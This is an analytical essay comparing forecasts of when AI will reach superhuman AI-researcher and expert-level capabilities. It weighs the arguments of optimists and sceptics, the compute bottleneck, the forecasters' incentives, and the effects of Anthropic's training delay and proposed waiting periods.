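LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor gave their views long before Kokotajlo and Christiano did, so the range may look wider than it would if everyone had answered in the same month. Hassabis's forecast has changed slightly since May 2025, and by November 2026 AIMultiple's list of predictions gave it as 2028 or 2029.

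Christiano's statement is about harm rather than ability. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, according to Mother Jones, and its reporter describes his fear as an outlier. Even among people who worry about an AI takeover, most think dangers that extreme are a few years away. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put transformative AI at 2050. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in November that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

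Amodei gave his numbers in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The VC Corner quotes him at 90% for the next ten years. gu-log (2026), another summary of the interview, adds that his hunch was one to three years. It also reports that he assigned half of the remaining 10% to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and half to the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results nobody can verify. A month before the interview, Fortune (2026) reported, he had written that powerful AI could come within one to two years. Because he wrote only that it "could", this is compatible with the 50% he gave later.

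### The case for a few years

Forecasters no longer have to assume a sudden burst of progress to expect an SAR soon. METR's study inside Anthropic estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues project an SAR in the second half of 2027 if AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. One of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026).

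Past errors support them too. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI on all four of its main measures, and AI researchers were off by 24 years on the first Millennium Prize problem. Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take a year or two. That record gives his forecast for the next three years some weight, though it is his own assessment.

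### The case for decades

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. In talks he compares them with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times(2\times10^{6})\approx10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

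That is about as much data, from sight alone, as all the text in a large language model's training set. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that machines will have to learn it from video and other sensory data.

The argument is persuasive for plumbing and surgery but weaker for mathematics and code, where AI has already done things the best people in those fields had failed to do. Someone could accept the whole argument, expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to be decades away, and still expect an SAR in 2027.

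Gary Marcus argues from the field's record of delays. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he recalls a 2023 promise that models would stop making things up within months, and a 2012 promise of driverless cars for everyone by 2017. When he wrote in 2025, driverless cars were running in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. Duplex, a system for doing tasks over the telephone that Google demonstrated in 2018, had still not fully materialised. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes him calling the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

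In December 2024 Marcus also bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. Taken at face value, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has a more than about 91% chance of managing at least eight.

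Narayanan and Kapoor set out a third position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They treat inventing a method, building useful products on it, and getting people to adopt those products as separate stages. Products take time because a system that is right most of the time may be useless where mistakes have serious consequences. Adoption takes longer still because organisations have to rearrange their work. They also think trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible at some tasks, such as forecasting elections, so a much cleverer machine would do little better.

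In another essay, from May 2025, they argued that AGI is not a milestone because building it would not immediately change the economy. They therefore give no AGI date to compare with Kokotajlo's. Part of their disagreement with him is about which event matters, but they do contradict each other on whether self-improving AI would overcome the obstacles they list.

### What each side stands to gain

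Critics of the early dates say that warnings of danger are good advertising. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model for safety reasons. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's piece for Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Anthropic's products still came out on schedule, and nobody outside the company can check either the old start date or the new one. But the piece accepts that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

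The share price rose by about 16% on the day of the announcement, but this is poor evidence of how investors reacted because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Amodei complains that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

METR's independence matters more, because its study led so many forecasters to change their dates. METR depends on Anthropic for access. One co-author of the study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, Mother Jones reports, and some METR staff have close friends at AI companies. METR takes no money from the companies, published these facts itself, and now requires staff in that position to step aside. Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

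The sceptics also have stakes in the debate. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company pursuing a different method. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and Marcus is best known for criticising the current approach.

Motives like these may bias a forecast, but they can't explain most of the spread. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) disagreed widely whatever their field.

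### Changed minds and changed panels

When a combined forecast moves, either people have changed their minds or, as with AIMultiple's headline date, it reflects different people.

The chart in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* avoids this problem because it follows the same forecasters from about 2023 to April 2026. It covers thirteen people, including Amodei, Hassabis, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra, as well as Metaculus and FutureSearch. Each has published at least two forecasts of roughly the same event, the point at which machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

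| Period | How the forecasts moved |
|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Mostly earlier, with a few exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu |
| During 2025 | Later for Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and Metaculus; earlier only for Benjamin Todd |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier for everyone who published an update |

Some of the swings in the published dates reflect real changes of mind, as in November 2026, when Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their SAR dates to 2027. FutureSearch acknowledges that its shared definition doesn't quite fit some of the people on the chart, so small movements mean little.

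The chart's more serious limit is that it includes only people who publish precise dates and revise them, which leaves out LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor. It can show that people who follow AI timelines closely have moved together, but not whether the sceptics have moved.

FutureSearch also points out that a forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next update. Someone at 40% who sees an even chance of rising to 60% must also see an even chance of falling to 20%. Otherwise they should already be above 40%. The group's forecasts moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. The evidence may have changed direction twice, or the group's members may be giving too much weight to the latest models. Tadepalli suspects something similar about November and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

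### From AI researcher to expert in every field

Sarma and colleagues sort the remaining disagreements into three groups: whether present methods can reach AGI, how fast capabilities would then rise, and how fast the results would spread. The sharpest dispute of late 2026 is in the second group, over how fast AI would go from an SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

The AI Futures Project treats this step as more AI research, which an SAR would do quickly. People with long timelines usually disagree. Tadepalli finds it plausible that fuzzy tasks would hold AI back, but has not studied the question enough to take a side. Amodei's 5% for tasks that nobody can verify is in effect his estimate of the chance that people with long timelines are right over a ten-year span.

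How long the step takes depends heavily on how much of it needs something from outside the laboratory. Suppose it would take *N* years at today's pace, that a fraction *f* of the work has to proceed at the world's speed (collecting records from hospitals, say, or waiting to see whether a business plan succeeds), and that AI makes the rest *s* times faster. Then

$$T=N\left(f+\frac{1-f}{s}\right)$$

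With *N* at ten years:

| Share that proceeds at the world's speed | Research 10 times faster | Research 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 30% | 3.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years |

Once research is ten times faster, making it another ten times faster matters much less than the share of the work that does not speed up. Kokotajlo's side has to argue that this share is tiny, while the sceptics only have to argue that it is not.

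People who think it is small can point out that a junior doctor becomes an expert after thousands of patients, not millions. Learning from few examples must therefore be possible, and an SAR might find out how. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, one participant suggested that people learn to drive quickly because they already know a lot about the world that is relevant. The participant expected AI to benefit in the same way, so that by the thousandth task it could draw on the previous 999.

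People who think the share is large reply that much of what experts know was never written down, and that experts learned it by acting in the world and seeing what happened. A data centre full of brilliant researchers, cut off from hospitals and customers, might have no way to learn it. People who hold this view can add that AI is improving fastest at work that a program can check. Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much that would speed up gains in AI's capabilities.

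An experiment could help settle this before anyone builds an SAR. Researchers could give an AI and a new employee the same few months of training in a job such as insurance claims, then repeat the test with each new model. If successive models needed fewer examples to learn each job, the AI Futures Project's assumption would look sound. If AI kept improving at AI research while its results in such jobs hardly changed, forecasters with long timelines would be right about the obstacle.

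### Computing power as a brake on the loop

The loop could also stall inside the AI company. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a thousand automated researchers with no more chips than before may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

Under Ryan Greenblatt's equation for software progress, enough research labour (*L*) can always make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments (*C*). An alternative with the same weights treats the two as much poorer substitutes:

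$$\text{software progress}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{0.55}{L}+\frac{0.45}{C}\right)^{-1}$$

However large *L* becomes, progress can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times its starting pace, unless *C* grows too. With chips held constant, the two versions give:

| Research labour, compared with the start | Greenblatt's equation | Poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.16 times as fast | 1.15 times as fast |
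| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |

The first row corresponds to the uplift that Tadepalli infers from OpenAI's staff survey. The two versions are practically identical at that level, so two forecasters could agree on every measurement made so far and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible with today's chips.

Tadepalli offers indirect evidence that AI's help with research does not yet decide which company leads. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models were competitive by November, though the company had seemed to be out of the race six months earlier. Its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help were decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI probably still have better unreleased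 models, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

Better evidence would come from a company that greatly increased its use of AI agents while its computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Anthropic and OpenAI have the records to check this but have not published enough of them. Until they do, outsiders can't easily separate the effect of more labour from the effect of more chips.

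### Benchmark gains and messy work

When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts notes that this figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group estimated that uplift was only 17% of what it had predicted for that point.

The group replied that the leading AI companies' revenue has since passed the scenario's figures. This is a fair but incomplete answer. Customers pay for real-world work rather than benchmark scores, but a company may buy AI in the hope of gains it has not yet seen.

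The November evidence is also mixed. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion drew support from OpenAI's figures, which showed a much smaller speed-up than METR found at Anthropic and, as Mother Jones notes, came with richer data. They add that recent gains were accompanied by enormous increases in spending and computing power, and that those increases may not continue.

Staff surveys don't reliably show how much AI raises productivity, partly because the answers depend on how companies word the question. Tadepalli suggests that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive, though the two are equivalent. With AI, Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours, a job that would otherwise have taken a working week. The task was unusually well suited to AI, but Tadepalli would still have been tempted to report the fivefold gain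 as a general figure.

A company could measure more reliably how much AI speeds up its work by choosing a set of ordinary tasks in advance, randomly deciding which ones staff may do with AI, and comparing the times. All the staff would have to take part, because differences in who volunteered skewed METR's experiment with programmers. Repeating OpenAI's measurement of unaided work on an unchanging set of tasks would show how much of the measured rise came from better models.

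### The weight of past technologies

Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all treat AI as a new case of something familiar. The statistician's version of this is Laplace's rule of succession. If people have tried for *T* years without success and nothing else is known, the chance that they succeed within the next *n* years is

$$P=\frac{n}{T+n+1}$$

AI research began in 1956, so *T* is 70. Under the rule, the chance of AGI is 5% by 2030, 23% by 2047 and 50% by 2097.

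The answer is very different if the forecaster counts effort instead of years, because far more people, money and chips have gone into AI recently than in the twentieth century. The same rule then gives an even chance by the time the total effort ever spent has doubled, which would be 2031 if doubling takes five years. We can't tell from the history of AI which way of counting is right, and people tend to choose the one that matches what they already believe.

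Comparisons with particular inventions have a similar problem. Electricity was slow to help factories because owners had to redesign them around it, but AI agents could do some of the redesigning themselves. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's reply, a participant asked whether the fastest-spreading technology in history might be an engineered organism, which reproduces without help. Software that can copy and adapt itself has something in common with both the organism and electricity, but electricity is the better comparison wherever a regulator, manager or customer has to agree to the change.

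History deserves more weight in forecasts of employment and economic growth than in forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). An AI company can adopt its own product within days, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, so it hardly faces the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. A hospital is much more likely to face such delays, as factories did around 1900.

### Deliberate slowdown

Some later dates come from the expectation that people will choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei wanted better security and alignment, and will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American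 AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on the forecasts is tiny. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland compares the delay with two waiting periods during which a company may not use a new model for research on more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days for every leading company.

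| Measure | Median delay to an SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for "dangerous capabilities" in general | – |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Pretraining is only one part of developing a model, and Anthropic's researchers carry on with the rest, so the company loses very little of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the loss. A waiting period causes more delay because it applies to each new generation of models, which is probably why the date for TED-AI slips further than the date for an SAR. The 60–90-day estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

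Even a strict law of this kind would delay TED-AI by less than half a year, so a forecaster who expects only such steps has no reason to choose a much later date. A delay of several years would need something like Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set greed and politics aside. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first.

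If American AI companies slowed down, their lead over Chinese companies might shrink much less than people fear, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American releases. This would weaken the usual objection to a slowdown in one country, which is that China would overtake it. If this is right, a long slowdown is more likely than most forecasters assume, and overall dates should be later than dates that assume no slowdown.

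Competition between companies has the opposite effect. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security, but 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The same forecasts by milestone

The next table puts the main forecasts side by side, with similar milestones next to each other.

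| Milestone | Who | When | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI does 99% of AI research | Thomas Kwa of METR | February 2026 | About 2032 |
| Machines can do an AI researcher's whole job, better and more cheaply | AI researchers | October 2023 | Between 2053 and 2116 |
| TED-AI | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | About mid-2029 |
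| TED-AI | Lifland | April 2026 | About mid-2033 |
| AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs | Scott Alexander | June 2026 | 2034 |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | About 2057 (2050 if it arrives this century) |
| General AI, including a robot that builds a model car | Metaculus | July–October 2026 | November 2030 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
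| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions | AI researchers (rough inference) | October 2023 | Early 2070s |

The dates range from 2027 to 2116. Of those 89 years, 69 are the gap between the survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). That gap probably has more to do with how the survey asked about the two events than with the events themselves.

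The forecasts of cognitive work from spring 2026 allow a fairer comparison, because the forecasters had much the same evidence. Kokotajlo's date for TED-AI was about 28 years earlier than the LEAP experts' overall date for AGI. The required skill levels can't explain why his date was earlier, since TED-AI has to match top experts and LEAP's AGI only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. LEAP's definition also limits cost and requires the panel to agree that AGI exists. Some of its experts may have allowed for wars or regulation, which Kokotajlo's forecast may have left out. These differences might account for several years, and the remaining two decades or so are real disagreement about AI.

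Kokotajlo and Lifland had built the same model and put the same test results into it, but in April their dates for TED-AI were still four years apart.
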